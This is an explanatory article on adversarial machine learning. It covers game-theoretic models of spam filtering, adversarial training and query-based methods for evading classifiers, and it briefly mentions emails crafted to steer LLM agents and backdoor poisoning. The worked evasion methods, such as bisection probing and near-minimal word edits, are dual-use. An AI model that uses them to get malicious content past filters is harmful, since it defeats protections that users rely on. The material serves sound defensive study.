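# Manipulated queries to deployed learners, and the prediction games that model them

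## What a query is, who can shape it, and what a game adds

A manipulated query is an input that somebody has chosen or altered to get a particular answer from a deployed machine-learning model. Email spam is the classic case. A sender whose advertisement keeps landing in the junk folder rewords and resends it until a copy reaches the inbox. The sender never touches the filter's code or training data. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual edits: senders misspell words that are common in spam or replace them with synonyms, and they add "good words" that are common in legitimate mail.

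These edits work because a simple filter adds up evidence word by word. A naive Bayes filter, the standard kind in the early 2000s, gives every word a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter sums the weights in a message, adds a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If a message is 5 points over the threshold, adding ten words with weights slightly below −0.5 will get it through without any change to the advertisement.

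The learner is the party that trains and deploys such a model, though researchers also use the word for the model itself. In training, an algorithm fits the model to examples, usually with the right answers attached, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. In deployment, the model receives new inputs without answers, called queries, and returns a prediction for each. For example, an email is a query to a spam filter, and a prompt is a query to a language model.

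The person who relies on the model often doesn't write the query. Anyone can send mail to an address behind a spam filter. When a language-model agent reads someone's inbox, a stranger's email becomes part of the text the agent acts on. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) examines emails written to influence such agents and finds that popular spam classifiers flag few of them. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that these emails look little like the text the classifiers were trained on.

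### Why test accuracy stops being informative

A learner usually estimates how good a model is by holding back some of the labelled examples and counting the model's errors on them. This count is a fair estimate of future performance if the training examples, the held-back examples and the future queries are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. An adversary breaks this assumption by making future queries depend on the model the learner chose (Brückner, 2012, *Prediction Games*), and therefore on the training data.

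Distributions also shift when nobody is trying to evade the filter. For example, spam changes as new products come into fashion. Methods for tracking this kind of drift treat the data as changing over time, but not in response to the filter. Fawcett observed in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that most data miners were not used to treating the data environment as something that reacts.

An accuracy figure is an average over the queries a learner is expected to receive. A filter that errs on 3% of ordinary mail gets certain messages wrong, and under the same-distribution assumption those messages make up 3% of the mail it receives. A sender who finds one of them can send it, or close variants of it, repeatedly. The error rate on that sender's mail is then close to 100%, although the filter has not changed.

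Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured the effect in *Adversarial Classification*, the founding paper of this line of work. They trained a naive Bayes filter on a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 96.7%. A simulated sender who knew every weight in the filter then added up to 20 words to each spam message, and the filter missed all 481. Although the filter now caught no spam, its accuracy over the whole corpus was still 83.3%, because most of the mail was legitimate and the sender had not altered it.

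That sender had far more information than a real one would. Still, later detectors have performed poorly against attacks that learn by querying. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) includes an automated attack on five phishing detectors, using messages that averaged 43 words. Against one detector, the attack changed about a fifth of the words, used roughly 120 queries per message, and cut accuracy from 88.96% to 13.86%. It left all five detectors with accuracy below 27%. Rewriting a message also takes less effort now. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites work in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and several classical models.

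### Evasion, probing and poisoning

Evasion means altering a query at prediction time so that the model's prediction is wrong, as with the padded advertisement. Probing means sending queries to learn how the model behaves, usually before an evasion. A spam sender might open an account with the email provider, send it test messages and see which ones arrive. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model is trained on, for instance by getting spam into the pool of supposedly legitimate mail that the provider will use to train its next filter.

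Other authors classify attacks a little differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts them by stage, with poisoning at training and evasion at deployment. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) groups probing and the evasion that follows it as "exploratory" attacks, and calls attacks on training data "causative".

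Queries can later become training data. Email providers, for example, retrain their filters on recent mail, so a message that is a query today may be a training example next month. Some attacks deliberately use both queries and training data. In backdoor poisoning, the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into a query to trigger the error. An adversary who can only send queries to a model that never retrains is limited to evasion and probing, but can still do a lot with them.

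### Describing an adversary

Anyone who claims that a model withstands manipulation has to specify the adversary. An adversary is defined mainly by its goal, what it knows, which changes it can make, and what it gives up to make them.

An adversary usually wants a wrong prediction, either one specific wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any error (an untargeted one). In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik points out that in detection problems only the senders of malicious inputs have a reason to change them, since the sender of a benign message is happy for it to look benign. Some adversaries may instead try to make the service unavailable, or use their queries to extract information about the model or the data behind it.

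Adversaries differ in how much they know about the system they attack. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the adversary has full knowledge of the system and black-box if it has little beyond the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall between, as when an adversary knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. Black-box adversaries also differ in what they get back from their queries. Some see the model's confidence scores, while others see only its decisions. A spam sender can normally expect to see decisions at most.

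A sender who can test messages against a spam filter can evade it by adding fewer words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A sender with no feedback, working from public word lists, could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. A sender who could run test queries needed only 30.

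Which filter is safer may also depend on what the sender knows. Lowd and Meek's second filter, a maximum entropy model (logistic regression over the same features), missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes while wrongly blocking legitimate mail at the same rate, and senders who had to guess generally found it harder to beat. But its weights were more extreme. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail provided 63% of the score change needed to release the median blocked message, compared with 13% for the best feature in the naive Bayes filter. A sender who can find such features might well prefer to face the maximum entropy filter.

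An adversary can rarely alter everything in a query. When Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated sender only replace words with synonyms, 408 of the 481 spam messages got through, whereas all of them did without that restriction. A malware author has to keep unchanged whatever makes the program harmful. Real manipulations can also be quite crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and showed no sign of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

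Transformation cost is the effort or lost usefulness that results when an adversary changes a query. Without it the problem would be trivial, because a spam sender could always get through by sending an ordinary letter, even though the letter wouldn't advertise anything. Dalvi and colleagues set the cost at one unit per added word and the value of a delivered message at 20 units, which explains the limit of 20 words.

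Most later work models the sender's cost as a mathematical distance between the original query and the altered one. Vorobeychik calls all the common cost functions highly stylised. Security and computer-vision researchers favour different distances, which he attributes largely to convention, since neither choice came from an analysis of real attackers. This is a serious weakness because a proof that a model withstands every change up to a certain size applies to real senders only if that size tracks their actual costs.

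### What a game adds

When a spam filter is retrained on rewritten spam, the sender rewrites it again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of this, and the two sides never reached a stable state. The filter learned to associate the sender's padding words with spam, so the sender dropped them. After a round without them, the filter treated them as innocent again. This cycle made the filter's performance alternate between two levels. Doing better requires choosing a model with the sender's response in mind, which is the kind of choice game theory studies.

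A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a cost or payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a prediction game, the learner picks a model, the adversary picks how queries will differ from the training data, and each player's cost depends on both choices. Brückner, who established the concept, calls the adversary the data generator. He treats all the world's spam senders as one player because their interests don't conflict. He treats each spam campaign as a separate game because senders want a profit from every campaign.

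The prediction games discussed from here on are contests in which someone alters queries. Brian Ziebart's group uses the phrase "adversarial prediction game" differently, for a way of training a classifier against an imaginary opponent who picks worst-case labels but doesn't alter inputs.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the theory. A learner chooses between a standard filter and a strict one. A sender has a batch of spam and can leave it plain or rewrite it. The standard filter lets through 1 message from a plain batch and 6 from a rewritten one; the strict filter lets through 0 and 3. Each delivered message lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and raises the sender's by 1. The strict filter also blocks some legitimate mail, which lowers the learner's payoff by 4, and rewriting lowers the sender's payoff by 4. The learner's payoff comes first in each cell.

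| | Sender leaves the batch plain | Sender rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard filter** | −1, 1 | −6, 2 |
| **Strict filter** | −4, 0 | −7, −1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The sender's best response is to rewrite the batch if the filter is standard (a payoff of 2 instead of 1) and to leave it plain if the filter is strict (0 instead of −1). The learner's best response is the standard filter, whichever the sender chooses.

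A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game, the equilibrium is the standard filter paired with rewritten spam, and the learner loses 6. This is the outcome to expect if neither player sees the other's choice before choosing.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first, expecting the follower to observe the choice and respond optimally. Suppose the learner must commit to one filter outright. If it commits to the strict filter, the sender does better leaving the batch plain than rewriting it, and the learner loses 4 instead of 6. The commitment must be binding, because once the sender has settled on plain spam, the learner would do better to switch back to the standard filter and lose only 1. A sender who foresaw that switch would rewrite the batch.

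The example also shows how a worst-case analysis can go wrong. Such an analysis treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A learner who believed that would expect the sender to do as much damage as possible, and so to rewrite under either filter, even when rewriting leaves the sender worse off. The learner would pick the standard filter, because losing 6 is better than losing 7, and never discover that the strict filter deters the sender from rewriting.

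Brückner objects that much of the earlier work treats the two sides' interests as exactly opposed. A fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details has interests that conflict with the email provider's, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Vorobeychik is less concerned. In his view, the error-maximising adversary is an approximation that has served the field well, and training against simulated attacks has worked even where the interests were not fully opposed.

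The order of moves is a separate modelling choice, and Brückner ties it to how a filter is used. Some filters check mail sent by a provider's own customers. These senders have to guess in advance how the filter works, and a wrong guess is likely to get the account blocked, so it is reasonable to model both sides as choosing simultaneously. A security firm that releases a filter to customers at intervals moves first, and senders can study the product until the next release. A filter on an incoming mail server may see a batch of new, unlabelled mail before it has to judge it, so the sender moves first. According to Dasgupta and Collins, the learner moves first in most of the literature, and *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) still sets the problem up that way.

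Models also differ in what each player knows. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's costs, though they conceded that this was unlikely in practice. In a Bayesian game, a player is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and assigns a probability to each kind. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), a defender faces an attacker with probability *p* and an ordinary user otherwise, and must classify the agent from its behaviour alone.

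All these models need an assumption about how well the adversary plays. Equilibrium analysis is based on the assumption that the opponent plays optimally. Dalvi and colleagues thought this highly unrealistic for spam, and added that standard game theory gives no guidance when the assumption fails. The attackers who cropped and blurred their phishing pages were probably not computing best responses.

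## The cheapest change to a query, and training against the worst case

A sender whose spam a filter blocks has to decide whether rewriting it is worth the trouble. Let *x* be the original message, *x′* the version the sender submits, *v* the value of getting it delivered, and *c(x, x′)* the transformation cost. The sender chooses *x′* to make this quantity as large as possible:

(*v* if the filter lets *x′* through, otherwise 0) − *c(x, x′)*

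Delivery is worth *v* to the sender whichever version of the message gets through. The sender therefore only needs to find the cheapest version that the filter lets through, and send it if it costs less than *v*. If it costs more, the sender should leave the message unchanged.

### A filter with two features

Suppose a filter measures two features of each message, *a* and *b*, on scales where zero is the average for all mail. It blocks a message when 3*a* + 4*b* − 5 is above zero. A spam message at (3, 1) scores 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the filter blocks it. Suppose also that changing a message reduces the sender's payoff by the straight-line distance between the old message and the new one.

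Lowering *a* by one unit takes 3 points off the score, and lowering *b* by one unit takes off 4. A move of length 1 lowers the score most, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, when it lowers *a* and *b* in the ratio 3 to 4. The sender therefore needs a move of length 8/5 = 1.6 to remove all 8 points. This puts the altered message at (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero and the filter lets it through. The sender makes this change only if delivery is worth more than 1.6.

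The answer changes if we measure the size of the change differently. If we add the changes to the two values together, the smallest change that lets the sender escape is to lower *b* alone, by 2. If we count only the larger of the two, the smallest change is to lower both values by 8/7, or about 1.14. Most research on image classifiers uses this second measure, limiting how far any one pixel value may move.

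The calculation treats every pair of numbers as a message the sender would be content to send. In practice, the altered message still has to convey what the sender wants to say. A spam sender with one watch advertisement that gets through can't use it to sell medicine. Without this condition, as Głuch and Urbanke (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness*, an adversary who has found a single input that the model gets wrong could submit it in place of every other input, and no imperfect model could withstand that.

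The condition that a change must preserve a query's meaning is hard to state formally, since a learner trains a model partly because nobody can write down which messages or images mean the same thing. Researchers use substitutes, such as a cap on the distance between the original query and the changed one, or a rule that the adversary may only rotate or shift an image. According to Głuch and Urbanke, defences often fit one such substitute so closely that the model has almost no protection against other kinds of change.

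### Why deep networks have the same weakness

Deep neural networks are not linear, but small changes can defeat them too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for a great many trained networks, an adversary can flip the predicted class with a change too small to see on a screen or hear through a loudspeaker. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem, but deliberately finding a harmful change takes fairly little computation.

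One explanation involves the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input. For the two-feature score it is 5. A deep network passes its input through many layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by as much as 1,024. The researchers who coined the term "adversarial example" calculated bounds of this kind for image networks and found them large. Such bounds usually overestimate the true constant, so a large one doesn't prove that a network is fragile, but it doesn't rule out very different scores for two nearly identical images.

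### A filter that expects to be fooled

Dalvi and colleagues solved the sender's problem for naive Bayes filters and then worked out how the filter should respond. The sender's utility is the 20 units per delivered message mentioned earlier, minus a penalty for the changes. The filter gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks. The general framework also subtracts a penalty from the learner's utility for measuring features, but this is close to zero in spam filtering.

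Each edit available to the sender has a cost and takes some number of points off the score. The sender needs a set of edits that together remove enough points at the lowest total cost. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues made the problem manageable by rounding the points to whole numbers. An algorithm can then find the lowest-cost way to remove each number of points using only the first feature, then the first two, and so on. If every added word costs the same, the sender can simply add the words most typical of legitimate mail, strongest first, until the message passes.

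The adjusted filter runs this reasoning backwards. An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how likely a spam sender is to write the message *x′*. The adjusted filter estimates how likely a spam sender is to write any message that the best attack would turn into *x′*:

*P*(receiving *x′* | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the sender would change into *x′*

The original *x′* counts in this sum only if the sender would have sent it unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it would cost too much. The rest of the filter stays the same because senders of legitimate mail don't alter their messages.

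In the two-feature example, a sender who values delivery at 2 would change (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28). The sender would also move every other spam message to (2.04, −0.28) if it lies on the line through those two points, on the blocked side and less than 2 units from (2.04, −0.28). The adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all these original messages, so it treats a message at (2.04, −0.28) as much more suspicious than before.

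Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on the mailing-list corpus, which contains 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages the filters missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

| What the sender does | Ordinary filter misses | Adjusted filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

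The ordinary filter had missed 94 messages when the sender changed nothing, so the adjusted filter caught all the extra spam that adding words had let through. It also blocked no legitimate mail in that case, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a sender is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

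The adjusted filter can therefore miss undisguised spam from a careless sender. Its formula assigns zero probability to a spam message arriving undisguised if the sender could have disguised it at a profit, so the filter lets such a message through. The filter is the best reply to one particular sender, who plays optimally against an ordinary naive Bayes filter and doesn't suspect the learner has adjusted it.

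The original paper contradicts three points in Dasgupta and Collins's survey, which says that both sides play a Nash equilibrium, that the game is zero-sum, and that the attack corrupts training data. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for a special case, in which each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the general question open. In their main experiments each side moves once, with the filter moving last, and in the many-round version the two sides never settled into an equilibrium. The game isn't zero-sum, because a blocked legitimate message hurts the filter without helping the sender, and the sender's editing costs don't benefit the filter. They also explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

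The sender in these experiments also knows every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The next section covers senders who have to learn about the filter by querying it.

### Preparing for the worst case

The adjusted filter depends on an accurate guess about what the sender will do. A learner can avoid the guess by choosing the model that does best against the most damaging change within some limit *e*. In symbols, the learner picks weights *w* to minimise

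the average over training examples of [ the largest loss(*w*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) over all changes *δ* no longer than *e* ]

where *y* is the correct label. The learner minimises a quantity that the adversary maximises, so this is a zero-sum game, and its solution is called the minimax solution. The transformation cost has disappeared from the formula. The adversary can make any change up to the limit for free and no change beyond it.

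The zero-sum assumption makes the mathematics much easier. Dasgupta and Collins note that the Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same outcome as the minimax solution, so the learner can find it by solving one optimisation problem. This equivalence fails when the two sides' interests are only partly opposed, a case covered below.

For the two-feature filter, the inner maximisation is simple because a change of length *e* lowers the score by at most 5*e*. A spam message that originally scores more than 5*e* therefore stays blocked after every permitted change. With *e* = 1, the message at (3, 1) still scores at least 3, so the filter blocks it, but a spam message that originally scores 4 can escape.

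One way to close the gap is to lower the threshold by 5 points, so that the filter blocks whenever 3*a* + 4*b* is above zero. Every spam message that the old filter would have caught is more than 1 unit from the new boundary, so a sender who values delivery at 1 no longer gains by altering it. But the filter now also blocks legitimate mail that used to score between −5 and 0, such as a message at (1, 0), which passed the old filter with a score of −2.

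Retraining the filter can work better than shifting the threshold, because it can also change the weights. A common training loss for linear filters, the hinge loss, penalises a spam message whenever its score falls below 1, in proportion to the shortfall. The worst-case version first subtracts 5*e* from the score, so the message needs a score of at least 1 + 5*e* to avoid the penalty. The 5 is the length of the current weight vector, so it changes if the weights do. Doubling all the weights therefore doesn't help, since it doubles both the score and the amount an adversary can subtract from it. The learner has to find weights that separate spam from legitimate mail by a wide distance.

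### Deleting features

The adversary's limit can also be a number of features instead of a distance. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary set up to *K* features of each message to zero, as a sender does by removing telltale words. The worst choice is easy to find for a linear filter, since it is the *K* features that contribute most to the correct answer. In the two-feature example, deleting *a* from the message at (3, 1) removes 9 points and lets the message through, while deleting *b* removes 4 and leaves it blocked.

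Training against this adversary discourages the filter from relying on any one feature, as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter did. Globerson and Roweis showed that the problem reduces to a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. It is still much larger than the problem for an ordinary support vector machine, the linear classifier they compared it with, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, rather than with their sum. They considered it feasible for around a thousand of each.

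Both methods were trained on only 50 emails at a time, taken either from a public collection of 4,601 emails or from one author's mailbox. On the public collection, the worst-case method made fewer errors at every level of deletion, including none. On the personal mailbox, it made fewer errors until about 20 features were deleted, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

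These tests are weaker evidence about adversaries than they may appear. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, which used the same set-up, the deletions were random rather than chosen to do the most harm. Globerson and Roweis also picked *K* by measuring errors on held-out examples with the same amount of deletion as the test set. The best value for telling fours from sevens with 50 pixels missing was 25. A learner who doesn't know how much an adversary will delete can't tune *K* this way.

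The deletion model also leaves out the sender's easiest trick, which is to add words. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* lets the adversary corrupt features as well as delete them, and choose different features for each message. It replaces the quadratic program with a linear one and proves statistical bounds on the resulting classifier's error.

### Adversarial training of neural networks

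Solving the inner maximisation exactly is impractical for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch of training images, the algorithm repeatedly nudges every image in the direction that most increases the current network's loss, keeping the total change within the limit. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on these altered images.

The approximation matters because the search may miss the worst change. Training then minimises a loss smaller than the true worst case, and Brau and colleagues point out that this leaves the learner without a guarantee. The only way to measure the network's robustness is to attack it with known methods. Many defences have looked strong, then failed against a better attack or a better-tuned version of the same one.

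Adversarial training makes a network much more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 93.1% of unaltered test images and 0.0% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8%.

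Larger networks and more elaborate training have narrowed the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models on the same tasks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, and 75.28% when an attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. So for about 18% of all images, an attack can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

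The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so the most robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on them. Differences in network design account for part of such gaps. The 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The trade-off is worse on harder tasks. With 100 classes of small photographs instead of ten, the robust models average 66.6% on unaltered images and 32.1% under attack.

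Some networks do come with a guarantee. Their designers build every layer so that it cannot amplify a change, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at 1 or below. Brau and colleagues explain that no change smaller than the gap between the network's two highest scores, divided by √2, can then alter the prediction. The same reasoning gave 8/5 for the linear filter, but here the true distance to the nearest error may be larger than the guaranteed one. The learner can calculate the guaranteed distance with the computation of a single ordinary prediction, but must train the network to keep the scores far apart, or the guaranteed distances will be close to zero.

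The guarantee covers only stability. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, it will be wrong about every nearby image too. The method also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no network of this type with guarantees as large as those for conventional image networks.

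A learner can also use attacks as training data. Głuch and Urbanke study an adversary who sees a model and returns examples of its errors, in proportion to how often each would occur naturally. In standard theory, reaching an error rate of *ε* takes a number of random examples proportional to *d*/*ε*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of classifiers is. With this adversary's help, the number of rounds grows only with *d* and a power of log(1/*ε*). If the adversary can't keep supplying such errors, its examples must follow some other pattern, which a detector might learn to recognise. Głuch and Urbanke present this as a step towards a defence, but they haven't built the detector.

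### Games in which the adversary picks labels

The label-choosing games of Brian Ziebart's group, in which nobody alters the inputs, are also zero-sum but serve a different purpose. *Adversarial Prediction Games for Multivariate Losses*, by Wang, Xing and colleagues, deals with the fact that some performance measures, such as those for search results, are too hard to optimise directly on the training data. The usual remedy is to optimise an easier measure, but Wang and colleagues keep the real measure and replace the training labels. One player predicts labels for the inputs, and an imaginary opponent picks the "true" labels that make the prediction score worst. The opponent's labels must match certain statistics of the training data, such as how often a given feature occurs with a given label.

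Behpour, Xing and Ziebart (2018), in *ARC*, call their adversary "less powerful" than one who manipulates data, and say that it represents the uncertainty from limited training data. Training against this adversary prepares a classifier for unfavourable labels on the kind of messages it saw in training. But a sender who moves a message from (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28) chooses the new message because the classifier gets it wrong, and the label game does not limit how often that happens.

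### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A spammer wants to make money and gains nothing from filter mistakes that don't help with that. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that adversarial training ignores attackers' goals and so defends against attacks nobody has a reason to make. An online seller may want a product to look more expensive than it is, but hardly ever cheaper. Someone tampering with road signs would gain more from some misreadings than from others. A model trained to resist every possible error loses accuracy on unaltered inputs, and may also resist the likely attacks less well than it could.

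They tested this on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals or vehicles, with an opponent who benefits only if an animal passes for a vehicle or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of images that the same type of network classified correctly after each of three kinds of training.

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animals and vehicles confused | Opponent who wants any error |
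|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against the animal–vehicle opponent | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against the worst case | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Knowing the opponent's goal raised accuracy by about 5 points on unaltered images and 6 under attack. The benefit was smaller when the opponent wanted the learner to confuse classes within a category, such as dogs with cats. Training for that opponent gained 3 points under attack and lost 1 on unaltered images. Worst-case attacks mostly cause this kind of error anyway, so worst-case training already prepared the learner fairly well.

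The last column of the table supports training against the worst case. A learner who trains for the animal–vehicle opponent but meets one who will take any error does 12 points worse than a learner who assumed the worst. Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained networks against opponents who wanted one specific wrong answer for each class, then tested them against the most damaging opponent with different targets. Training against many possible opponents reduced the harm from a wrong guess, but worst-case training still gave better protection. It also doesn't require the learner to know the adversary's motives. Globerson and Roweis defend their deletion game on similar grounds, since it needs no model of how features come to be missing.

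Worst-case training still needs a limit on the size of the change, and a sensible limit depends on what the adversary stands to gain. In the two-feature example, a sender who values delivery at 1 will never make a move longer than 1, so lowering the threshold by 5 points is enough. A learner who prepares for moves of 1.6 has to lower it by 8 points, which blocks more legitimate mail and adds no protection against this sender.

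## How an adversary learns about a model by querying it

The sender in the last section knew every weight in the filter. A sender who sees only whether each message arrives can recover much of the same information. Suppose the sender has one message that the filter blocks and another that it lets through. The filter's answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them. To find that point by bisection, the sender queries the message halfway along, keeps the half whose ends get different answers, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries locate the point to within 1/1024 of the original distance. This works on any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same query.

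Suppose a filter blocks a message when 3*a* + 4*b* − 5 is above zero. The sender's spam is at (3, 1), and an ordinary message at (0, 0) gets through. The filter blocks the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), so the line between the two messages crosses the filter's boundary somewhere between that midpoint and (0, 0). The next query, (0.75, 0.25), gets through. After ten queries that each halve the remaining interval, the sender has located the crossing, which is near (1.15, 0.38), to within about 0.003. The spam would have to move a distance of 1.95 to reach that point, while the shortest move that evades the filter is 1.6.

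To find the smallest change that gets the message through, the sender can vary one feature at a time. By bisection, it learns that the message gets through once *a* alone falls by 2.67, or once *b* alone falls by 2. The weights on *b* and *a* are therefore in the ratio 4 to 3. After about twenty queries, the sender has enough information to calculate the move to (2.04, −0.28).

### Near-cheapest evasion of a linear filter

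Lowd and Meek built a general framework on this idea in 2005 and named it adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The adversary starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and may query any input it likes. It also has an ideal input *x*, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and a transformation cost *c*(*x*, *x′*) for using *x′* instead. The benchmark is the minimal adversarial cost:

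*M* = the smallest *c*(*x*, *x′*) over all inputs *x′* that the classifier accepts

A class of classifiers is *k*-learnable in this framework if some algorithm always finds an accepted input with a cost of at most *k* × *M*. The number of queries the algorithm uses must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs.

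Finding a low-cost input that the classifier accepts is easier than learning the classifier, because the adversary needs only one such input and doesn't need to know how the classifier treats the rest. The difficulty also depends on the costs. If all inputs cost the same, the adversary can use the accepted input it started with and never send a query. But if the classifier accepts only two inputs, an adversary who knows the higher-cost one can find the lower-cost one only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many possibilities.

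Linear classifiers are easy to evade when the features are continuous and the adversary's cost is a weighted sum of the changes to them. The adversary changes a blocked input into an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The adversary then bisects on that feature to get very close to the boundary, and from there measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the answer, which gives its relative weight. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimal cost as the adversary wants, with a polynomial number of queries.

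Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so a sender can't change a feature gradually. Even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is then NP-complete, and so intractable in general. But the adversary doesn't need to know this for every word. Lowd and Meek showed that if every change counts equally, the adversary can always find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

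The algorithm treats the accepted message as a heavily edited version of the ideal spam. It tries undoing each edit and replacing each pair of edits with a single different one, and it keeps the result whenever the filter still accepts the message. It stops when none of these steps works. At that point, no accepted message has fewer than half as many edits. If one did, at least one of its edits would do more to get the message accepted than some pair of the current edits, and the algorithm would have made that swap instead of stopping.

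Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on the two Hotmail filters described earlier, which used almost 290,000 features. The simulated sender could add or remove words from one of three lists: a 23,000-word dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost above minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
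|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

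The cost was never more than 50% above the minimum, although the theoretical limit is 100%. The maximum entropy filter, which had more extreme weights, was easier to evade on every list.

Dasgupta and Collins write that the experiment found messages within 17% of the lowest cost "while using a few thousand queries". The 17% is correct for the median run, but the query count is too low, since even the smallest median was 9,000 queries. The results also leave out runs in which the sender never found a first word that changed the decision, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real sender could usually get past this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails.

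A sender would have trouble mailing 9,000 test messages to one account unnoticed. However, Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and said that domain knowledge can significantly reduce the number of queries. They also assumed that the filter stays the same throughout, and left open whether what a sender learns would still help after the provider retrains it.

### Evasion without reconstructing the model

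The method for continuous features estimates all the weights before it looks for an evasion. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that the adversary can skip this step. They studied classifiers whose blocked inputs or accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. For a linear filter, both sets are convex. For an anomaly detector that accepts only inputs inside a sphere around normal behaviour, the accepted set is convex. The number of queries needed to reconstruct an arbitrary convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features.

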